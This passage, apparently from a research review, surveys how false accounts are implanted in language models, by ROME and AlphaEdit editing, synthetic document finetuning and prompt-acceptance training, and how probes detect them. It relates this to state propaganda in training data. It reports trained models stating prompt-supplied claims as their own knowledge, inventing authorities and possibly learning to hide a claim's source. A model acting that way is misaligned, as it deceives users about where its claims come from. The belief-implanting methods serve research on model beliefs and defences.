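The matrix C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v, so the model retrieves the new value. For another subject with key j, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀj, which is small if the two keys have little in common. The added matrix is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, and the method is called rank-one model editing, or ROME.

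The edits worked well by the standards of the time. In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, the edited model practically always gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one, and did so for 96.4 percent of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects, the correct answer remained more probable 75.4 percent of the time, down from 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary finetuning of one layer reduced that figure to 40.4 percent. An edit could also change details that nobody had edited. After one stating that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine.

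### A successful edit does not locate a fact

If tracing finds the layers where a model stores a fact, edits to those layers should work best. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could state correctly. Tracing placed many of them in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits at layer 6 worked for those facts too. At layer 6, the tracing effect and edit success had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13).

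The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent. Tracing also added little, at most 3.2 percentage points, when the researchers tried other editing methods and tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer explained much less of the variation in many of these tests, so the small gain is unlikely to be due only to ROME succeeding so often that tracing has little left to predict.

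Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. This is plausible because every layer adds to the same running vector. They think causal tracing reveals where the model carries information about a fact, but that where to intervene is a separate question. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also warns that readers could infer too much from ROME's results.

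A successful edit shows that changing a model at some point is enough to alter its answer, but it doesn't show where the original answer came from. If a researcher edits layer 6 and the model stops calling China a democracy, the claim may have been in layer 20, or the original answer may have come from an official voice or a trained output policy that the edit overrode.

An edited fact can also leave a different trace in the weights than a learned one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form of a ROME update can reveal the edited layer, and how the altered matrix can reveal which relation the edit changed. Ordinary training is unlikely to leave such a regular pattern.

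### Ripple effects and linked claims

A model that has absorbed a new fact should also adjust what follows from it. If it now places the Space Needle in Paris, it should also place it in France and no longer count it as a Seattle landmark. Researchers, including Cohen and colleagues in 2023, have tested for these ripple effects by asking edited models about simple implications as well as the edited fact. ROME's edits work in only one direction, which is an obvious weakness here. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

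The problem is worse for a political narrative. To make a model treat China as a democracy, an editor would have to change its answers about how leaders take office, what the people's congresses can do and how many people live in democracies. Some of those changes would conflict unless the editor also supplied an explanation, such as a different definition of democracy.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran into a more technical difficulty when they broke narratives up into single-sentence edits. One of their stories was that Kansas voters had narrowly removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022, when they had voted to keep them. A short edit such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" does not specify which amendment it concerns. A longer sentence can identify the amendment, but the activation at the end of the subject then contains information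 about all the preceding words, so the edit attaches the new value to the whole phrase instead of to the amendment. Making more edits for each claim, with different wording, did not consistently help.

Some claims also lack a named subject for the model to look up. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME and other editors to moral judgements, mainly in GPT-2 XL, and builds the key from the last token of a phrase describing an action. Praise for a political system is also a judgement, but it usually comes with a long argument about history and institutions that does not fit into one key and one value.

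### Three ways to implant a false account

Slocum and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could come to treat a false account the way it treats ordinary knowledge. They call the degree to which it does so belief depth, and measure it by whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, defends it under pressure and represents it like known facts. They wrote a description of several paragraphs for each false claim, with background and supporting evidence, and sorted 24 claims by how hard they expected them to be to implant:

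| Class | Example of an implanted falsehood | Conflict with what the model knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | A 2024 uprising against Syria's President Assad failed | None, because the training data ends earlier |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Contradicts reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Contradicts technical knowledge |
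| Egregious | Western intelligence services fabricated the Berlin Wall | Contradicts basic knowledge of the world |

Several of these stories would fit in propaganda, but the researchers invented them rather than taking them from any government's output. They report results by plausibility, so it isn't clear whether political claims behave differently from claims about concrete.

For the main experiments, the researchers implanted one account at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, using three methods. For the first, another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and they kept the most effective one. The second was AlphaEdit, a newer method related to ROME that makes many edits at once and is designed to leave other facts unchanged. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on 40,000 generated news articles, textbook passages and other documents that all treated the account as true,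 mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

### Using and defending the implanted claim

The tests of generality asked about the claim indirectly. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F had to write software for an oven, advise on safety in commercial bakeries and estimate bakeries' equipment maintenance costs. Prompted and document-trained models usually relied on the false claim, though less often when it was egregious. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. Another language model judged the answers and set aside ambiguous ones, so the results cover only answers that clearly favoured one account.

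Models trained on the generated English documents gave the false account just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, as we would expect if the languages share a representation of the claim. But commercial models are more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, so a single shared belief is unlikely to fully explain their answers.

Prompting failed when the researchers challenged the models. They told the models that someone had finetuned them on something false, asked them to find errors in their own answers, and had another model argue with them over four turns. The prompted model first said that the Kansas amendment had passed, but when asked what was wrong with that answer, it replied that 59 percent of voters had rejected the amendment. The document-trained model defended the false result throughout the debate and explained its apparent contradictions.

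Models trained on documents kept most of the implanted claims, except the egregious ones. The model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Letting Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, had little effect on six implanted claims. The model rarely changed position while reasoning, perhaps because its training had not rewarded it for questioning claims it already treated as true.

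Training on paraphrases of one description worked nearly as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much worse for indirect questions. Copies of a single government script might therefore teach a model to repeat a claim without using it elsewhere, although the spread of official language to other kinds of website could provide some of the missing variety.

### Documents that announce their own falsity

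Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every generated document that its content was false, in one version listing exactly which parts were untrue. When asked, the model could recognise from the warnings that the documents were false, but training on them still implanted the more plausible claims. The warnings weakened the effect of training only for egregious claims.

A different instruction did prevent implantation. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a system prompt told it to pretend the false account was true. When they removed that prompt, the trained model no longer gave the false account. They suggest that the training changed the model's role-playing but not its normal answers.

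This has some bearing on whether models learn the claims in state media or only its voice. If a model learns official text as lines for a particular character, the claims may stay with that character, as they mostly did when Llama learned to speak as Darwin. But the results with warnings suggest that marking a text as unreliable is not enough to keep its claims separate. Articles that debunk propaganda are a different case because they usually argue against the claim throughout, while these documents supported it after the warning.

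### Standard and adversarial probes

To examine internal representations, the researchers fitted a truth probe to 200 true and false answers to simple classification questions. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions about each implanted account, filled in either the true or the false answer, and measured:

implanted belief rate = share of questions on which the probe rates the false answer true and the true answer false

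The rate was high in most classes for both prompting and document training, and low only for the most egregious claims. By this measure, the models had come to represent the false account as true and the correct one as false.

A probe fitted to general knowledge could miss a difference that another probe would find, so Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true accounts together in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects it had not been trained on. They then fitted an adversarial probe to 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. They labeled each statement by whether it was actually true, so the probe could learn what distinguished implanted falsehoods from facts. It detected the subtle and egregious falsehoods, but failed on all the claims about events after the knowledge cutoff and on three of the five about earlier events.

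The researchers call the undetected claims linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge. That is slightly too strong, because a probe fitted directly to so few statements could probably separate them, as Frank showed with shuffled labels. The test shows only that the directions the method found on the other 59 subjects did not work on these claims.

The result for the latest events is also less surprising than it sounds. The model had no record of what happened in Syria in December 2024, so it had no older knowledge that could have exposed the falsehood. Even before it was trained on the false versions, it leaned towards many of them, because the real events were surprising. The three earlier claims are better evidence, since the model's original training data contradicted them.

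This suggests that the amount of competing coverage may matter more for state narratives than how false a claim is. A model could completely absorb a false report about a remote county that only official outlets mention, because such a report is like an event after the cutoff. A claim that foreign newspapers have disputed for decades is more like the Kansas vote.

### Detection without disbelief

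A probe could distinguish an implanted falsehood from a known fact even if the model represents both as true, because the two could differ in other ways. For example, the generated documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, perhaps because the generating model represented the claims as unusual.

Slocum and colleagues implanted true accounts alongside the false ones so that the probe could not succeed just by recognising generated material. Without the true accounts, the probe detected more of the falsehoods about earlier events. They also used a sparse autoencoder to break a probe down into features. Some features responded to conspiracy theories and false statements, as expected of a truth probe. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to things being normal or traditional. A probe that relies on normality would flag a surprising claim even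 if the model fully accepted it.

The same applies to official claims. A probe might separate sentences about whole-process democracy from other political facts because those sentences use stiff vocabulary. To use that result as evidence that the model disbelieves them, a researcher would need to show that the probe groups true statements written in the same official style with the other facts.

### Why prompts flip a probe and personas do not

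The standard probe's results seem to contradict the study of historical personas by Sturgeon's team. A system prompt was enough to make the standard probe rate falsehoods as true, but in the Sturgeon study, a system prompt describing Darwin hardly moved the false claims of his era towards "true". Both teams used Llama 3.3 70B, so the choice of model doesn't explain the difference.

Slocum and colleagues chose the most convincing of 20 prompts that argued for the claim they were about to test, whereas the persona prompts described a speaker and left the model to infer what he thought about the aether. This difference fits the experiments with Gemma, in which probe readings flipped mainly for claims the model had already argued for in the conversation.

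The probes were also applied to different text. Slocum's team probed the activation at the end of a multiple-choice answer, where it is easy to confuse the true answer with the best answer according to the prompt. Prompting had a more moderate effect when the model answered in ordinary sentences, though the probe was also less reliable there. Telling the model to scrutinise what it had been taught lowered the probe's reading much more after prompting than after document training. So for prompted models, the probe was probably at least partly measuring which answer the prompt called for.

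Sutradhar and Roger (2026) got a different result in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they would favour at the end. With it, they measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" came up while Qwen3-8B processed text based on a false claim in its prompt. These words came up far more than when the prompt contained no claim, so the model apparently still represented the claim as false. The comparison with the earlier result is imperfect, because the model was smaller, the prompt stated the claim without arguing for it, and another model had written the text. But the result was much the same when the model only read the prompt.

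Researchers could settle most of this by running both probes and the lens on the same claims, using one prompt that contains arguments for the claim and another that only describes a speaker. Until then, a flip in a truth probe's output after a prompt is weak evidence that the model has changed what it treats as true.

### Training a model to accept its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger mainly wanted to change this behaviour. They trained a single model on documents about many false claims, putting each claim in a marked field of the prompt before its document. They then put new claims in the field and measured how often the model acted on them without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

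The starting point was low partly because the original model often went along with the claim but explained that the prompt had supplied it. After training, the model more often stated the claim as its own knowledge and invented authorities to support it. The falsity words in the Jacobian lens also dropped to about the level for true claims. A model can therefore learn to endorse any claim that appears in a certain place, including claims it has never seen before.

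The habit was weaker than a belief implanted by documents about a single claim. The model abandoned claims more often when a user insisted that reliable sources disagreed, and it did worst on egregious claims and claims about events after its training cutoff. Further reinforcement learning, which rewards chosen outputs, made it mention the prompt less. But that training rewarded almost exactly what the researchers measured, so the model may only have learned to hide where the claim came from. The new claims also came from the same generator as the training claims.

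Something similar may happen with web search, and this is worth testing. If developers reward a model for using retrieved pages smoothly, without phrases such as "according to this article", it could also learn to drop the attribution from a state news report.

### From implanted claims to web-scale training

Finetuning on one subject affects a model in ways that ordinary pretraining may not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models finetuned for narrow purposes, including 20 with implanted false accounts. They ran unrelated web text through each model before and after finetuning, and averaged the change at each of the first five tokens:

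δ = mean(h after finetuning − h before finetuning)

The subject of the finetuning was evident from δ even though the text was unrelated to it. When the researchers translated δ into words, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 words were relevant, depending on the type of model. When they added δ to the activations of a model trained on false baking advice, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista with instructions for a cake. An automated investigator given these results identified the general subject of the finetuning for 91 percent of the models. Without them, it identified the subject for 39 percent, even when it could ask each model 50 questions.

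Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a slight, constant bias towards cakes can improve a model's predictions. In two of the three models tested, undoing the change along δ made predictions worse on the finetuning documents but better on ordinary web text. Broad post-training left little or no trace. Mixing web pages into the finetuning data removed most of the trace, though in one small model this also weakened the implanted claim.

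Slocum's main models were finetuned on equal numbers of web pages and generated documents, which should have reduced the problem. The model used for the adversarial probes was finetuned without web pages to save computation, so some of what those probes detected may have been a mark of the finetuning. Sutradhar and Roger report that finetuning on a single false claim also made models worse at telling real things from invented ones. A generally more credulous model might accept an implanted claim more easily than it would have in pretraining.

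Slocum's mixture also differs from web-scale pretraining data. Half of its documents supported the false account and presumably almost none disputed it, whereas state-coordinated text is only a small share of pretraining data and appears alongside pages that ignore or contradict it. The model also learned the false account after post-training, even later than Llama 2 learned scripted news.

Experiments that implant false accounts show that text alone can make a model use a false claim, defend it and represent it much like a fact. They do not measure how often state media has done this in commercial models. An experiment closer to real propaganda would scatter official articles thinly through pretraining, vary how many pages dispute them, and apply the tests of belief depth to the resulting model. Slocum and colleagues also caution that they studied isolated factual claims, not connected systems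 of belief or values, and a state narrative usually contains both.

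## Whether training records who made a claim and how reliable they are

A careful reader of official and independent articles would keep track of who said what. A model could do this by storing each claim with its source, so that it can later attribute the claim to the state. Or it could learn less from sources that have proved unreliable, without storing where any particular claim came from. There is better evidence for this discounting than for stored sources, but the discounting depends heavily on how the model encounters a source's track record.

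### Truthful and untruthful authors

Pretraining does not label statements as true or false, yet probes can partly tell them apart. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models learn the difference from who wrote the training text. According to their persona hypothesis, writers who are usually right share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. Grouping these writers helps a model predict their text, and the model can then write as a member of a truthful or an untruthful group.

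Finetuning Alpaca on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised its rate of truthful answers on unrelated ones from 39 to 74 percent, while finetuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 10 percent. Finetuning on ordinary trivia questions did not help. But many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so the model may partly have learned to answer "no". On another set of misconceptions, truthful finetuning raised the rate only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error, though untruthful finetuning lowered it to 31 percent.

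To control who wrote what, the team then trained small transformers from scratch on invented arithmetic. Each line named an author and gave an equation, such as "A | 3 op 2 = 5". Every operator had a true meaning (addition in this example) and a false one (such as subtraction, which would give 1). In one version of the data, authors A and B nearly always used the true meaning of all four operators, and C nearly always used the false one. The model saw other authors use only three of the operators. When it had to complete their equations with the fourth, it gave true answers for authors who had been truthful with the other three and false answers for those who had not.

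In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful about only two operators, with little overlap, and the model generalised erratically. It gave false answers even for the most truthful new author, because the most similar known author was wrong about the fourth operator.

A state newspaper is more like these mixed authors. It may be accurate about football results but follow the official line on elections, so a model can't learn a single level of trust for it. If formality is one of the features that mark truthful authors, a model might also group a state news agency with the BBC.

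Probes on the first kind of model also recovered the true answer from its activations at least 92 percent of the time and the false answer at least 79 percent of the time, far above a control, whoever the author was. The model apparently computed both answers and used the author's name to choose between them. A large model could similarly have learned both that China is a democracy and that it is not, with the implied speaker determining which it states. But every line of the toy data has a token naming its author, while a large model usually has to infer the author from the text.

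Later work suggests that a truth direction can form without recognisable styles. Ravfogel and colleagues removed all such cues from their artificial text, and the direction still emerged because false statements appeared together. They also found some clustering in annotated news articles, where two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance (0.09 against 0.044 percent). Such labels usually record whether a text presents an event as having happened, so the count may reflect clusters of denials more than clusters of errors. In a more direct test, Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer about 4.5 times as much probability when the question followed two true sentences as when it followed two false ones.

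### Learning which source to believe

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest evidence that a source's track record can change what a model learns, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They invented two sources, which I will call R and U, and represented each with a random six-character string so that a model could know nothing about either in advance.

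In the first stage of finetuning, the model reads definitions from source R such as "R xyz Cleopatra", which means that xyz is another name for Cleopatra. Separate documents contain questions about xyz with answers that fit Cleopatra, such as that xyz was a queen. Source U provides definitions such as "U abc Socrates", but the answers about abc do not fit Socrates. One might be that abc lived in the United Kingdom. Therefore, only R's definitions help the model predict other documents.

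In the second stage, the model reads only new definitions, such as "R bgn Darwin" and "U qwe Curie", with no questions to show whether they are right. The researchers then ask what bgn and qwe did. If the model has learned the definition of qwe, it should answer "scientist". The finetuned model, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, answered more accurately about names that R had defined, although the new definitions from both sources were equally good. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. It was greater in larger models and also appeared in Llama 2.

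The researchers offer a partial explanation. One training step on a definition changes the weights θ to:

θ′ = θ − η ∇L(definition)

Here L is the prediction error, ∇L is its gradient, and η sets the size of the step. To a first approximation, the error on a question then changes by:

−η ∇L(definition) · ∇L(question)

The definition helps more with the question when the two gradients are more closely aligned. After the first stage, the gradients were better aligned for R's new definitions than for U's, even though the model had not yet trained on either. So the model had reached a state in which statements from R had more effect on its answers. It is unclear why ordinary training leads to this state.

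In one control, when asked directly who a name referred to, the model did better on definitions from a third source it had never seen than on R's. On that test, the effect looks more like distrust of U than trust in R. When the researchers trained on both stages' data at once, the order reversed and the model did better on R's definitions.

The researchers fitted a linear probe to the model's activations for questions about a name, to test whether it could identify which source had defined that name. With the standard word order, the probe did no better than chance. The model weighted the sources differently but kept no record of them that the probe could read. A model that learned from state media in this way might give official claims less weight without being able to identify them as official.

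When the source came after the definition, the effect disappeared on one test and was weaker on the other. News reports often name the source only after the claim.

*Taken out of context* (2023) used news sources instead of random strings. Two sources described invented chatbots differently, and examples of the chatbots' behaviour agreed with one source more often than with the other. In every condition, the finetuned models learned to give the more reliable source's answers. Like the alias experiment, this one used small sets of invented facts rather than the text developers use to train large models.

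### Credible names and explicit warnings

Changing the apparent source inside realistic documents has made little difference to what models believe. In one test of synthetic document finetuning, Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite real and respected people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all. The model believed the false accounts equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken belief on some measures, though this changed the documents more extensively. Whether the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly mattered much more than whether they were realistic.

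The test shows that attributing a claim to a prestigious source adds little when thousands of documents repeat the claim. It doesn't show that models are unaffected by a source's record, because it included no sources with a bad reputation, such as a notorious tabloid. Every document also supported the same false account, so the model could not learn from them that one source was more reliable than another.

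Slocum's team also tried adding a line at the top of each document saying it was a fake from "Makebelievistan". Like the plainer warnings, this reduced belief only in egregious claims.

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, measured how well models keep an epistemic frame, meaning the status a reader gives a text, such as fact, fiction or propaganda. Penman trained Qwen3-8B on false accounts, with and without strongly worded notices before and after each document saying that its content was untrue. In one account, the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Another described an invented dentist in Portland. Two broader sets covered 24 invented novelists and 50 invented subjects from different fields. The table gives the share of answers that treated the content as false, and the last two rows are for the method described below:

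| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without a notice | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents marked as untrue | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| No notice, gradients edited towards "fiction" | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| No notice, gradients edited towards "planted test material" | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |

The average was about 9 percent with notices and 15 percent without them, so the notices did not help. The figures for Sheeran and the dentist are rough because each comes from only five questions, asked repeatedly near the end of training.

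Penman contrasts this with prompts, where models easily understand that a document is fiction. But understanding a label is not the same as disregarding what it labels, even in a prompt. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models a reliable and an unreliable source and told them to ignore the unreliable one in a summary, and no model managed to keep its influence out completely. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave Gemma and Qwen models multiple-choice questions with a hint from a source of stated reliability r. If there are four options and the source's errors are spread evenly, Bayes' rule gives:

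change in log-odds of the hinted answer = log(3r / (1 − r))

A source with 25 percent reliability is only guessing, so its hint should have no effect on the answer. At 0 percent, the hinted answer must be wrong. Both models still moved substantially towards the hinted answer in both cases. An official claim in a retrieved article could therefore influence an answer even when the system correctly labels the article as state media.

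### Editing the gradient instead of the text

Since notices in the text fail, Penman tried to impose the frame on the learning itself. The model's original weights stay fixed, and training changes only an adapter, a pair of small matrices A and B added to each of the model's attention and feed-forward weight matrices W:

output = Wx + BAx

A separate network, which Penman calls Goggles, changes the gradients that update A and B. Penman trains this network as follows:

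1. The original model answers questions about a set of documents while a prompt tells it that they are fiction. Its answers become the target.
2. A new adapter trains on the same documents without any notice. For each token, the network takes the adapter's input, its current output and the incoming gradient, and computes a correction that is added to the gradient.
3. The model with the new adapter answers the questions without being told that the documents are fiction. Penman measures how far its word probabilities are from the target. On unrelated questions, they should stay close to those of the original model.
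4. Penman adjusts the network to reduce both differences and repeats the process with other documents, covering about 4,000 subjects in all.

The network then stays fixed. It can process new documents, and it is no longer needed once the adapter is trained.

Models trained this way treated the false content as false about 91 percent of the time, averaged across two frames ("fiction" at 88 percent and "planted test material" at 95 percent). Their scores on two standard benchmarks did not fall, and their knowledge of real facts about the same subjects hardly changed.

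Among these studies, the "planted test material" frame comes closest to the label "this is what the state says". It attributes the documents to a named source, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. For the dentist, 79 percent of the answers that rejected the content also named this source. For Sheeran the figure was 10 percent, on a set that included questions where the source was less relevant. No answers to neutral questions mentioned it. So a model can store a source along with the content it learns, and its answers can name that source when someone asks whether the content is real.

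However, Penman built the frame into the network and chose which documents to pass through it, so the model did not infer the source from the documents. A frame for Chinese state media would need its own training run, which takes about 12 hours on 16 high-end processors, and someone would have to identify the state media articles. The frame would also have to be subtler than "fiction", because many state news reports are accurate. Penman did not test a frame that leaves the truth of a claim open.

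It is also not known whether the method would work in pretraining. Penman tested one model with 8 billion parameters and changed only small adapters. The frame did not take hold if the adapter's learning rate was lower than the rate used to train the network. A simpler method, training the model directly on answers given under the right prompt, worked at least as well on the two accounts where Penman tried it, but it needs new questions and answers for every subject.

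### Why a record works better than a notice

Why do models learn to discount source U but not a document that announces its own falsity? The training loss suggests an answer. For one document it is:

L = −Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

A notice adds a few dozen words, but the model still has to predict hundreds of words written as if the claim were true, and knowing the claim helps with many of them. The model could learn to use the claim only after a notice, but if no other document contradicts the claim, using it elsewhere doesn't make the model's predictions worse. In the first stage, by contrast, a model that relied on Source U's definitions would get the answers in other documents wrong. Over many such cases, the model learned something about the source that carried over to new definitions.

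The conversations in which Slocum's team told a model to pretend seem to contradict this. They also contained no corrections, but the false account did not persist after the researchers removed the instruction. Perhaps post-training had already taught the model, over many conversations, that a system prompt applies only to the conversation it opens. The same instruction at the top of an ordinary document did not fully prevent the belief, which supports this explanation.

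Penman's network also learned from thousands of subjects how to treat a claim. Sutradhar and Roger used similar training to teach models the opposite habit of accepting whatever appeared in a marked field of the prompt. After two objections, the trained models still held a false claim from that field in 47 to 55 percent of conversations, compared with 0.6 percent for the original model. The loss of internal signs of falsity in the trained models is harder to interpret, because the finetuning may have changed the representation so that the tool no longer detected those signs.

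Researchers could test this account fairly easily by marking thousands of documents as state media and adding other documents that refute many of their claims. If the account is right, the model should then learn less from new documents with the same mark, even when nothing refutes them. It would also be useful to have some documents only quote or debunk the claims. Apart from any notice, the documents in Slocum's and Penman's experiments asserted their claims, so we can learn little from them about how a model learns from a foreign newspaper that quotes an official in order to disagree.

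### Web addresses as labels

Crawlers record the address of every page, so pretraining data already comes with one kind of source label. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's name before each document for the first 90 percent of training and left it out for the rest, so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way did as well on ten benchmarks as one trained normally on 50 percent more text.

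Replacing each site's name with a random string worked equally well, so the model needed only a label showing which documents belonged together, not the meaning of "Wikipedia". It could presumably learn the habits of a state news agency in the same way, from what the agency's pages have in common.

The labels also affected the model's answers. On a test of common sense, it scored 54.7 percent with no address, 60.9 percent when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 percent when it began with the address of the anonymous forum 4chan. This suggests that the model had learned to associate the quality of an answer with the kind of site. But Gao and colleagues did not test whether it treated claims from some sites as more likely to be true. Short topic labels generated by a language model improved benchmark scores almost as much as addresses did, so the gain from addresses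 may have little to do with reliability.

Later studies found that labels speed up training only if they are specific. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), URLs helped but quality scores and broad topic labels did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) got a similar benefit from finer labels, including a more detailed quality score. A single label for all "state media" might therefore be too coarse to help.

Training with labels can even make a model worse when its prompts lack them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages and found that labels helped with long prompts, from which a model could infer the missing label, but hurt with short ones. A question like "Is China a democracy?" is short and gives few clues about which kind of source the answer should draw on.

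### When official text loses its address

Using web addresses as source labels would miss most official Chinese text, since nearly nine in ten of the pages that Waight's team matched were outside known government and news sites. It could also credit text to the wrong source. If a biotech company's website repeats a paragraph from a party newspaper, the label would identify the company as the author. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how closely their tags tracked the accuracy of definitions, and when the tags were unrelated to accuracy, the model stopped distinguishing between the sources.

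Republishing can also make an official source seem reliable even when its claims are false. In these experiments, a source counts as reliable if it helps to predict other documents in the training data, whether or not its claims are true. An official article may predict much of the Chinese web text about politics because so many other pages use the same phrases, so a model trained mainly on such pages could learn to treat the source as highly reliable. Text from outside China would correct this only if the model connected it with the same claims.

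Without a usable label, a model might still favour the truth if false claims were harder to learn. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with mathematical problems that appeared in the training data once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The measure was:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong answer))

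A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50 percent. The largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, scored 59 percent when the errors were random and about 49 percent when they all followed one consistent false rule, so it did not favor the truth in the second case. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast. When the consistent errors outnumbered the correct solutions by four to one, the model favored the error in 90 percent of pairs.

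Central scripts similarly make official claims consistent, while independent journalists who dispute them may disagree with each other about details. But in a differently built dataset, the truth had some advantage over one consistent false rule, so consistency isn't the only thing that matters. Krestnikov also makes no claim about commercial models, which learn from many sources with competing accounts.

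Real misinformation can also mislead through its wording. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 that exaggerated the number of people arrested for arson. Some models did not retain the exaggerated number but still said that people had been arrested for arson. The misleading wording had this effect even when the researchers kept the number in the training text at 24, so a filter that checked only the figures would have passed those posts.

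Developers could label official text by its wording instead of its web address, using the kind of matching that Waight's team used to count it. A paragraph would then keep its label wherever it was republished. But the label would also apply when critics quoted the paragraph, and a model might then learn to discount the rebuttal along with the claim.
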